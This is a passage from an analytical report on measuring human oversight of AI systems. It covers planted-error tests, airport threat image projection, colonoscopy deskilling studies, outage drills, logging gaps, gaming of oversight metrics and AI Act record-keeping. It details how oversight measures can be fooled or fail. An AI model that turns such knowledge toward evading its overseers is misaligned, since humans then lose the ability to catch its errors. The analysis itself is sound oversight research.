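|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
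| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Having them review the commands that the check let through would have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%. This is a problem for any institution that relies on human reviewers to catch what its automated checks miss.

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about 2 points. How well the result applies to people at work is much less certain. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer who might lose her own files would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may be hard to recognise. The hit rate of working developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

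About 17% of testers who met the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. The artificial setting is less of a problem for this comparison because all the testers worked in it. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, more of them would have met the command late.

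*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (2026) describes a similar decline among doctors at a Montreal hospital. In examinations with AI alerts, they found precancerous growths in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without the AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day, so ordinary tiredness doesn't seem to explain the decline.

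Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a poor human score supported making auto mode the default. The check targets destructive and irreversible actions, so it was presumably well suited to these commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. As Willison points out, the check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. An independent team should repeat the experiment. Still, the check's hit rate was more than six times the testers', and a favourable choice of commands is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

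### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports plant errors every day through threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds prerecorded images of bombs, guns or knives to the images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether it had projected one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the false item. Britain regulates the practice for cabin baggage. *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by the supplier QinetiQ, says the company has supported the practice for more than 20 years.

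Threat image projection is also meant to keep screeners alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and real bombs in luggage are extremely rare. The projected items give screeners more to find, so the hit rate is measured on people who get constant practice. That rate might fall if the airport stopped projecting them.

The best evidence on whether the scores reflect screeners' ability to detect real items comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared scores from 1.2 million projected images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's hit rate on projected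 images raised the odds of finding the item by almost half, enough to turn a 79% chance into about 85%. An earlier study cited in the paper found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

The scores are better for ranking screeners than for estimating their detection rates. Screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of smuggled ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons. The size of the gap also depends on how hard the auditors make the covert tests, because screeners were far less likely to pass the hardest tests than the easiest.

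Buser and colleagues also calculated how many projected items an airport needs before it can tell good screeners from weak ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variance in screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Test designers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, as it does here, since the EU prescribes extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold. If an airport multiplies the number of items by k, reliability rises from r to

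kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If 100 items give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 items and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. If the benefits agency plants 100 errors a month, each of its 20 reviewers sees about 60 a year. If the reviewers differ as much as the screeners did, their individual scores would have a reliability of about 0.58. The agency could use the results to track the group's performance, but it shouldn't discipline anyone over them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended pooling data and using a large library of items that represents what screeners have to find.

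The average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. But the average screener saw about 690 projected images a year, and the images in use at any time showed at most about 500 different objects, so screeners saw the same objects repeatedly. As scores approached the maximum, screeners also became harder to tell apart, and the number of items needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%. That makes screeners easier to compare, but it would also lower the hit rate even if nobody's skill had changed.

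The X-ray machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners searched the images themselves instead of checking an AI's output. The results support using planted errors as a method but don't show how well people correct AI.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Planted errors test whether people notice when the AI is wrong, while drills that switch it off test whether they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence on the second question comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the days without it worked like a routine drill.

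The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

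In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

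The results with AI are another reason for caution. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only the ability to work without AI, their detection rate with it should have been higher than before it was introduced. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would have affected results both with and without AI, as would a habit of looking less carefully if it carried over to the days with AI. The study can't separate these explanations.

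In a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss in detection without AI. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that detection without AI was lower after the doctors had used it than before.

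| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, with AI on others | After the AI had gone | After the AI had gone |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

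The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. These doctors also detected no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. On average, they performed the final set of examinations about four months after those with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

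If they are right, the Polish design is the better guide to a sudden outage, because an outage would affect people who had been using the AI the day before. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that also supports this view, in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. Doctors could develop a habit of waiting for the AI's marker within weeks, long before they forgot what an adenoma looks like.

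The evidence remains thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI from the start had better results in later colonoscopies, but it followed only six doctors.

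A real decline in unaided detection wouldn't necessarily mean that the doctors had become worse overall. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it. A fall in performance without AI would be a warning even if performance with AI was rising.

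### Pilots, outages and office drills

In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, three of the Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating. They draw a comparison with aviation, where they say excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills, and cite *Flying the needles*, a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann. Airlines have an advantage over hospitals in testing such skills, because they can test manual flying in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody.

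An unplanned outage is in some ways a better test than a drill, since nobody can prepare for it. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the computer scientist Catherine Menon warns that if a cyberattack suddenly removes AI, clinicians who are used to it may perform worse than they did before using it. But an outage is a useful test only if someone records what staff manage to do. Hospitals and agencies could decide beforehand what to record and keep the forms somewhere that doesn't depend on the AI.

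In the benefits agency, about 4,800 claims arrive each working day, and the 20 reviewers can decide about 290 a day without the AI. We already know from these figures that they couldn't keep up, but a drill could show whether they decide those 290 correctly, how long they take to get started, and whether they pick out the claimants who can't wait.

Drills can also cover the other two levels of steering. At a random moment, a manager could order a supervisor to suspend all automatic refusals and time how long it takes. Technicians could install an invented savings rule in a copy of the system, and caseworkers could check how many test claims the copy decided according to the rule. Real emergencies and difficult policy changes may be years apart, so without drills the agency would have almost no data on either level.

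### Reviewers who recognise the test

Reviewers may learn to spot planted errors. Buser and colleagues report that airport screeners sometimes recognise projected threat images because they look artificial, and that screeners in one survey judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method.

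Let s be the share of planted errors that reviewers recognise as planted, and suppose they catch all of these. If they catch the rest at their true hit rate h,

measured hit rate = s + (1 − s)·h.

With s at 10% and h at 80%, the measured rate is 82%. If s rises to 40% while h falls to 70%, the measured rate is still 82%, so familiarity can completely hide a real decline in h.

The agency can partly remedy this. Copies of the AI's own past errors should be harder to recognise than artificial X-ray images, because they look like its other proposals. If the agency introduces new planted errors every quarter and scores them separately from equally difficult old ones, the gap between the two scores will show how much familiarity contributes to the score. It could also imitate the airport's covert tests by sending in claims from invented people with forged payslips, which would test everyone who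 handles a claim, not just the reviewer.

Instant feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who only ever sees projected threats may wrongly assume a bag is safe once she learns that the system projected nothing. The agency should therefore wait until the reviewer's decision is final before revealing which proposals were planted.

### Harm to real people

If a reviewer misses a planted refusal, a real claimant could lose her income. Airports and Anthropic avoided this harm because they planted only an image or a piece of text. The agency could hold back every planted proposal after review, but if reviewers miss 20 planted errors a month and the system fails to stop one in a hundred of those, a wrong decision will go out about once every five months. Using invented claimants avoids the danger, though reviewers may find them easier to recognise.

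Switching off the AI can also do harm. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 2.9 percentage points more patients on days with AI than on days without it. If the AI caused the difference, every 100 examinations without it would leave about three more patients with an undetected adenoma. In their reply to the letters, the researchers point out that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI, so the actual harm is uncertain. The benefits agency can avoid most of this harm because a reviewer can decide a claim alone and then compare her decision with the AI's proposal before anything goes out. A colonoscopy doesn't allow this, since it is over once the doctor has finished.

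### Readiness on the day of the drill

Staff who know the date of a drill can prepare for it, so the drill will measure the institution at its best. Random dates largely solve this, but even a surprise one-day drill reveals little about the third week of an outage. By then the agency would have a backlog of about 67,000 claims and a tired staff.

A drill also makes it obvious that the AI is off, so people know they have to look for themselves. They get no such warning when an AI system quietly starts making mistakes, so a good drill result can't replace a test with planted errors.

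Results also go out of date. If a fifth of the agency's reviewers leave each year, four of the 20 people who passed this year's drill will be gone by the next. Small, frequent tests are better than one large annual one. If all 20 reviewers decide ten claims a month before seeing the AI's proposals, the agency gets 200 unaided decisions. At an accuracy of 90%, each month's result would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would probably show up within a month or two.

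## Problems in collecting and comparing the data

Whoever plants an error or runs a drill records what happened, but the five series depend on records that staff and suppliers make during ordinary work, usually for other purposes such as billing or fixing faults. Those records have gaps and can change for reasons unrelated to anyone's ability to steer.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, collects such problems from a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops included 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. (These numbers add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250.) The report lists difficulties that people mentioned and doesn't measure how common each one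 is. It is also mainly about monitoring AI systems, not the people who supervise them. Human-AI interaction took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

### Missing and scattered records

Unlogged events distort the intervention rate most, because people often intervene outside the software. A supervisor may phone the supplier and ask it to suspend automatic refusals, which the agency's log does not record. Suppose staff at the benefits agency intervene 60 times a month and half of these interventions are logged. A year later they intervene 40 times a month, but a new phone system raises the logged share to 90%. Logged interventions rise from 30 to 36 a month, although the true number has fallen by a third.

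One workshop participant pointed out that staff may also use AI that their employer doesn't know about, including on personal devices. If a reviewer pastes a claim into a chatbot on her own phone and copies its verdict, the agency will record a human review.

Scattered records mainly affect the measurement of correction time, because the stages of a correction often take place in different organisations. One supplier might read the payslips for the benefits agency, another propose the decisions and a third make the payments. To follow an error from the wrong decision to the repayment, staff have to join the agency's complaints file to all three suppliers' logs. If they can make each of the three links for 90% of errors, and the failures are unrelated, they can follow only about 73% of errors from start to finish. The errors they can't follow probably include many of the hardest cases.

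Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier, and cite a paper on how communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of many agents at the same instant. A difference of a few minutes between two suppliers' clocks would make it impossible to check a two-minute deadline like California's for driverless cars, but it doesn't matter for a correction that takes seven months.

Short log retention also makes correction time harder to measure. The payslip fault in the earlier example began on 1 March, and the agency finished repaying people 213 days later, on 30 September. If the agency kept logs for six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, it could delete the record of the first wrong decisions on 1 September, while it was still working out whom to repay. Errors can also last much longer than six months, as Robodebt's did for more than three years.

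### Figures that can't be compared

Differing definitions mostly affect comparisons of override rates and review shares between institutions. Suppose reviewers at each of two agencies alter 4,000 of 100,000 proposals a month, and 1,000 of those alterations change the outcome. One agency counts every alteration and reports an override rate of 4%, while the other counts only changed outcomes and reports 1%. The share of decisions with human review is also hard to compare when platforms label automated moderation inconsistently.

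Many people at the NIST workshops wanted common standards. Some also said that useful metrics vary by use, so a single definition may never suit everyone. An agency can avoid much of the difficulty by storing both the AI's proposal and the final decision in full, because analysts can then apply different definitions to old records.

The lack of an agreed record of which decisions were wrong is most damaging when interpreting override rates. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that correct answers for checking a deployed system are often late, expensive or unavailable. Experts also make mistakes. In the earlier example, which assumed that checkers make none, a random sample of 500 approved proposals contained about 3 errors if the AI had improved and about 37 if the reviewers had weakened. If the caseworkers who re-decide the sample are right 95% of the time, they will disagree with about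 28 approvals if the AI had improved and 58 if the reviewers had weakened. The two cases can still be distinguished, but an agency that counted all 28 disagreements as errors would overestimate its error rate ninefold. A second caseworker could review only the disagreements, which would take another 14 to 29 hours.

A change in the mix of cases can reverse a trend in the override rate. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency override 1% of simple proposals and 10% of complex ones.

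| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, simple claims | 1% | 1.2% |
| Override rate, complex claims | 10% | 12% |
| Share of claims that are complex | 20% | 10% |
| Overall override rate | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The rate rises by a fifth for both kinds of claim, but the overall rate falls because there are fewer complex claims. The agency can show the rise by applying the second year's rates to the first year's mix of claims, which gives 3.4%. This requires a fixed rule for what counts as complex. If the AI sorts the claims and the supplier then updates it, the correction for case mix will also be wrong.

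Serious events are rare, so their numbers can change a lot from year to year by chance. This matters most for safety stops and for the correction times of grave errors. If the agency has eight safety stops over two years and the underlying rate stays the same, the stops will split at least as unevenly as two and six about 29% of the time. A year with no safety stops is compatible with a true average of three a year. Ten agencies could learn much more by pooling their figures, provided they agreed on what a safety stop is.

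Commercial secrecy makes both the intervention rate and policy response harder to measure. The robotaxi companies, for example, have refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. If a supplier doesn't announce its updates, the agency can't tell whether refusals fell because of the minister's new rule or because of a new model. Suppliers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. The details of a model may be trade secrets, and fraudsters could exploit knowing which claims nobody reviews. But neither reason justifies hiding from the agency which version of the model decided a claim, and the agency should require this information in its contract.

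Series breaks can affect all five proxies, as happened to interventions when California abolished disengagement reports. Override rates are especially prone to them because each new version of the AI changes what reviewers have to correct, and people at the workshops said they had trouble keeping up with suppliers' rapid releases. When a definition changes, counting by both the old and the new one for a few months gives a ratio for adjusting older figures, but the adjustment is valid only if the ratio was about the same in the past. When the AI changes, the agency could run the same 500 old claims through both versions, if the supplier still offers the old one, and count how many proposals differ.

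### Reasons not to look

An agency that searches for its own errors will find some, and its published figures will get worse. Participants at the NIST workshops complained that organisations have no incentive to report incidents and that some benefit from withholding information the public could use. They also mentioned competitive pressure, the cost of monitoring and slow procedures. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on human subjects.

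Workshop participants also worried about the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are already available. An agency's case software probably logs overrides, but measuring policy response requires caseworkers to re-decide claims by hand. An agency could therefore publish its override rate for years without finding out whether its AI follows new rules.

The first gap highlighted in NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied AI 800-4 in March 2026, is insufficient research on feedback between people and AI. Such feedback could badly distort the override rate. Suppose the supplier retrains the benefits agency's AI every quarter on the reviewers' decisions. If the reviewers habitually reject valid claims from people with irregular hours, the AI will learn to propose refusing these claims. The reviewers will then have no reason to override it, so the override rate will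 fall even though valid claims are still being refused. The ICO's *Human review* guidance warns that reviewers can introduce errors into an AI system in this way, and advises organisations to have a procedure for re-examining a reviewer's decisions.

The AI can also influence the reviewers. After reading thousands of its proposals, they may start to treat the same claims as normal that the AI does. Asking them to decide claims before they see the AI's proposal wouldn't reveal this, because they would make the AI's mistakes on their own. The agency could instead give them claims that experienced caseworkers settled before it introduced the AI, and compare the two sets of decisions.

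### When a series becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. People at the NIST workshops named this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as a major problem for monitoring. The psychologist Donald Campbell described a related effect in the same decade. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

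Both laws would apply if the benefits agency set an override quota. Suppose reviewers examine 40,000 proposals a month and find good reason to override 1,200 of them (3%), but their manager, worried about rubber-stamping, demands 2,000 (5%). Reviewers could make up the other 800 by correcting the spelling of street names. The override rate would then stop showing how well they catch errors, as Goodhart's law predicts. They could also meet the quota by rejecting 800 correct proposals, and the harm this did to claimants would be an example of Campbell's law.

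A target for review time is just as easy to meet. A reviewer who must spend at least 12 minutes on each claim can open six files at once, wait 12 minutes and approve them all, which adds 72 minutes of review to the log. The agency can catch this by comparing total logged time with hours worked, but it would still miss a reviewer who opens one file at a time and doesn't read it.

Staff can shorten the reported correction time by reclassifying errors. If the agency repairs 80 errors in 10 days each and 20 in 100 days each, the mean is 28 days. If staff relabel 15 of the slow ones as changes in the claimant's circumstances, the mean drops to about 15 days. A supervisor with a quota of interventions can meet it by stopping the system on a Sunday night, when it has no claims to process. Managers with a target for policy response can redefine which claims a policy affects. In the earlier example,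 the new income rule reached 90% of the affected claims. If the remaining 10% all involve handwritten payslips, and managers declare such payslips outside the policy's scope, the response rises to 100%.

Where reviewing is very poor to begin with, a minimum review time is probably better than no target, since it will make at least some hurried reviewers read the file. But the agency then needs a different measure to find out whether the target worked. Unannounced planted errors work well because reviewers can't easily raise their hit rate without catching errors, as long as the agency also counts the correct proposals they reject. It also helps if the people who collect the figures don't report to the managers being judged by them.

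### The cost to reviewers

Recording reviews leaves less time for reviewing. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop*, a blog post from a company that sells risk-management software, points out that most systems ask reviewers to justify an override but accept an approval with one click, so disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. Kovrr recommends asking for a brief reason in both cases. If a reason takes 20 seconds, the benefits agency would spend 222 hours a month on 40,000 reviews, the working time of about one and a half of its 20 reviewers. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of all reviews would cut this to 22 hours, and approvals and overrides would still take equal effort. But the ICO expects organisations to log the reasons for overrides, and a one-in-ten sample would leave most of them unrecorded.

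A reviewer whose software times every claim is also under constant observation, and she may reasonably fear that a slow week will count against her. That fear can alter the data, because reviewers may avoid overrides if the software records them, as may have happened in Polish job centres.

Replacing names with codes and publishing figures only for the whole team protects reviewers only partly, because in a team of 20 a manager who knows the shifts can often guess who is behind a code. Full anonymity would also prevent the agency from checking whether a reviewer is competent in a type of claim, or from re-examining the work of one who makes serious mistakes. A reasonable compromise is for someone outside the reviewers' line of management to hold the list of names and open it only for purposes the agency has agreed with staff beforehand.

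Under the AI Act, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace (European Commission, *Article 26*). This duty concerns the AI system, so a notice could satisfy it without mentioning that the case software will also time the reviewers.

### The claimants' privacy

A record detailed enough to show whether a reviewer considered the right evidence will often reveal a claimant's income, illness or family situation. Removing the claimant's name may not be enough to hide their identity. Timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could let outsiders identify its users, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. They also cite a warning that companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without consent.

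The usual solution is to publish totals. These are enough to calculate the override rate, which is one total divided by another. But monthly counts cannot be used to measure correction time, because they do not track individual errors from start to finish. Totals also prevent outsiders from adjusting for case mix or applying a different definition.

Statistical offices often hide small counts so that nobody can recognise the people behind them. Suppose an agency's AI wrongly refuses 100 claimants with an unusual type of pension, four in each of 25 towns, and the agency hides every count below five. A table by town and pension type would show none of the 100 refusals. Offices can also add random noise to each published figure. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 hardly affects a count of 2,000 overrides, but it could change a count of six safety stops to 20 or to a negative number.

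An AI model can also read the records and report only general patterns, as Anthropic did in its studies of Claude users. People then don't have to read private material, but they also can't check the model's classifications against it. Rao and colleagues note that Anthropic's analysis tool can't determine for certain what users intended. This limitation matters most when measuring the share of decisions with meaningful review, because that depends on what a person knew and considered when she approved something.

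Outside researchers could instead work with the full records inside the agency, on computers from which only checked results can be exported. This preserves nearly all the detail, but approval is slow and few researchers get access.

### What institutions must or should record

The AI Act will require some of these records. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use it. Under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty and requires them to report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

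The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems like the benefits agency's. Under this amending law, the rules will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same 2030 date. The agency might therefore have no legal duty to keep these logs until 2030, and a private company with an unchanged older system might never have one.

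The start date for providers' incident reports is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a regulation database, says the duties to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents have applied to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so it is uncertain whether anyone has to report now. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*. The training company AI CERTs summarises the draft deadlines as two days for a widespread infringement or harm to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

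The amendments also make comparison harder. The Commission lost its power to impose a standard template for providers' monitoring plans and must instead publish a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. The regulation's stated reason is to give providers flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation. That is reasonable for a small company, but it means two benefits agencies with different suppliers may get records they can't compare.

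In the United States, NIST suggests relevant statistics in a voluntary Playbook. They include counts of system overrides, the degree of human oversight, and response times and downtime after incidents, according to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the privacy organisation EPIC. NIST is revising the framework the Playbook is based on and will then update the Playbook, according to a notice on NIST's *Manage* page.

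For human review, the ICO also advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions and what they considered in reaching them, log overrides with the reasons for them, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to test whether review is meaningful. This is close to using a planted error.

| Record | Status | Series it could support |
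|---|---|---|
| Logs that the AI generates (AI Act) | Compulsory from December 2027 at the earliest | Number of proposals, for the override rate; running time, for the intervention rate |
| Serious-incident reports (AI Act) | Compulsory, but the effective start is unclear | Correction time for grave errors |
| Override counts, response times and downtime (NIST) | Voluntary | Override rate; part of correction time |
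| Overrides with reasons, and reviewers' considerations (ICO) | Regulator's advice | Override rate; to some extent, the share with meaningful review |

The override rate is the best supported of the five series. Policy response is the least supported, because none of these provisions calls for recording the date of a policy decision or listing the claims it affects. An agency that wants to measure policy response will have to keep its own records.

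### A minimum event record

The benefits agency could use the same record format for every event that matters to steering, such as a proposal, review, intervention, discovered error, repayment or policy change.

| Field | What the agency records | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case or process | A code shared by all events about the same claim, or the name of the process if no single claim is involved | Following an error across suppliers |
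| Event type | One entry from a fixed list, with safety stops, redirections and takeovers separate | Intervention rate |
| Time | Start and end, by one clock for all suppliers | Correction time; policy response |
| Claim type | A category assigned by a fixed rule, not by the AI | Adjusting for case mix |
| Versions | The AI model and the instructions in use | Finding series breaks |
| Policy | The rule in force, the date the minister decided on it, and whether it changes the result of this claim | Policy response |
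| Content | The AI's proposal and the final decision, in full | Override rate under any definition |
| Actor | A reviewer's code, a supplier or an AI system | Separating human acts from automatic ones |
| Review | The documents the reviewer opened and the time she was active in them | Share with meaningful review |
| Reason | A choice from a short list, for approvals as well as overrides | Telling corrections of substance from trivial ones |
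| Later finding | Whether the decision was right, who judged this and when | Hit rate; false override rate; correction time |
| Test | Whether the event was a planted error or part of a drill, hidden from reviewers until they have decided | Keeping tests out of the ordinary figures |

Suppose the AI proposes to refuse a claim on 3 March. A reviewer opens only the AI's summary, spends 40 seconds on it and approves the refusal. The claimant complains on 20 April, a caseworker discovers on 2 May that the AI misread a payslip, and the agency pays the claimant on 9 June. All five events have the same case code, so an analyst can tell that the review was nominal, that the reviewer missed an error and that the correction took 98 days, 48 of them before the claimant complained.

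Software can fill in most of the fields, but people have to enter the reason and the later finding, and an official has to enter each policy decision on the day the minister makes it. At one kilobyte per event and 300,000 events a month, a year's records take up less than four gigabytes, so storage costs don't justify deleting them early.

Privacy is a reason for an agency not to keep full records of all claims indefinitely. The agency could keep each full record until the period for appeals and corrections ends, then delete the case code and shorten the timestamps to the month. It could still calculate the override rate from the reduced records, but it could no longer trace errors it discovers later. To estimate how many old errors remain undetected, it should keep the full records and underlying evidence for a random sample of 1,000 claims a month for at least two years.

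## Computing a resilience indicator from the series

After six years of such records, the benefits agency would have 72 monthly figures for most of its series. In principle, a resilience indicator computed from these figures could show that the agency is recovering more slowly from disturbances while its average results still look normal.

### Critical slowing down

*Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) explains resilience with a ball in a cup. Small knocks keep the ball moving, and the slope of the walls brings it back to the bottom. If the cup becomes shallower, the ball returns more slowly and strays further. In some systems, a gradual change in conditions flattens the cup until it no longer holds the ball, which rolls into another cup. The tipping point is when the cup stops holding the ball, and the slower return beforehand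 is called critical slowing down.

The simplest model of this is

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise.

Here x is the deviation from normal in month t, such as how many more errors than usual are in the agency's backlog. The noise stands for new disturbances, such as a wave of unusual claims, and φ is the share of a deviation that remains a month later. Suppose the backlog is 100 above normal and nothing else happens. The next month it will be 50 above normal if φ is 0.5, and 80 above if φ is 0.8. If φ reaches 1, deviations never fade.

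The half-life of a disturbance is ln(0.5)/ln(φ), and the variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ².

| φ per month | Half-life of a disturbance | Variance of x, if the noise has variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 months | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 months | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 months | 10.26 |

When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, disturbances last three times as long and the variance about doubles, because each disturbance is still fading when the next one arrives. This can happen without any change in the average backlog. An analyst can estimate φ without waiting for a crisis, because in this model it equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each month's deviation and the next month's.

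### From monthly figures to an indicator

The standard three-step procedure comes from *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012).

The analyst first removes the trend. If the backlog grows steadily from 200 to 500, the early months are all below the average and the late ones all above it. Neighbouring months then look alike, which raises the autocorrelation even if the agency recovers from disturbances as fast as ever. Dakos and colleagues subtract a smoothed curve, a moving average in which the nearest points count most. A curve that is too smooth leaves some of the trend in the data, while one that is too flexible removes the slow fluctuations the analyst wants to measure.

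The second step is to estimate φ and the variance in rolling windows, typically half as long as the series. With 72 months, the first window covers months 1 to 36, the second covers months 2 to 37, and so on, giving 37 estimates of each. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (Lehnertz, 2024) describes the choice of window length as a compromise, since a short window holds too few data for a precise estimate and conditions may change within a long one.

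Finally, the analyst tests whether the estimates rise over time, usually with Kendall's τ. This is the share of all window pairs in which the later estimate is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. If the later estimate is higher in 80% of pairs and lower in the other 20%, τ is 0.6.

Neighbouring windows share 35 of their 36 months, so a few odd months can push many estimates in the same direction. This makes a high τ weaker evidence than it looks, and the usual significance tables don't apply because they assume independent values. The analyst should instead simulate thousands of series with a constant φ and count how often they produce a τ at least as high as the observed one.

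The indicator also depends on the settings used to compute it. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, combined four ways of removing trends with four ways of removing seasons, and found that the method's success depended heavily on such choices. An agency should fix its settings before it looks at the results, because a result picked for being the most striking of all sixteen combinations will mean very little.

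### Why six years of data are too few

The agency can avoid the overlap by comparing two separate windows, the first 36 months and the last 36. The standard error of an estimate of φ from n months is roughly

√((1 − φ²)/n).

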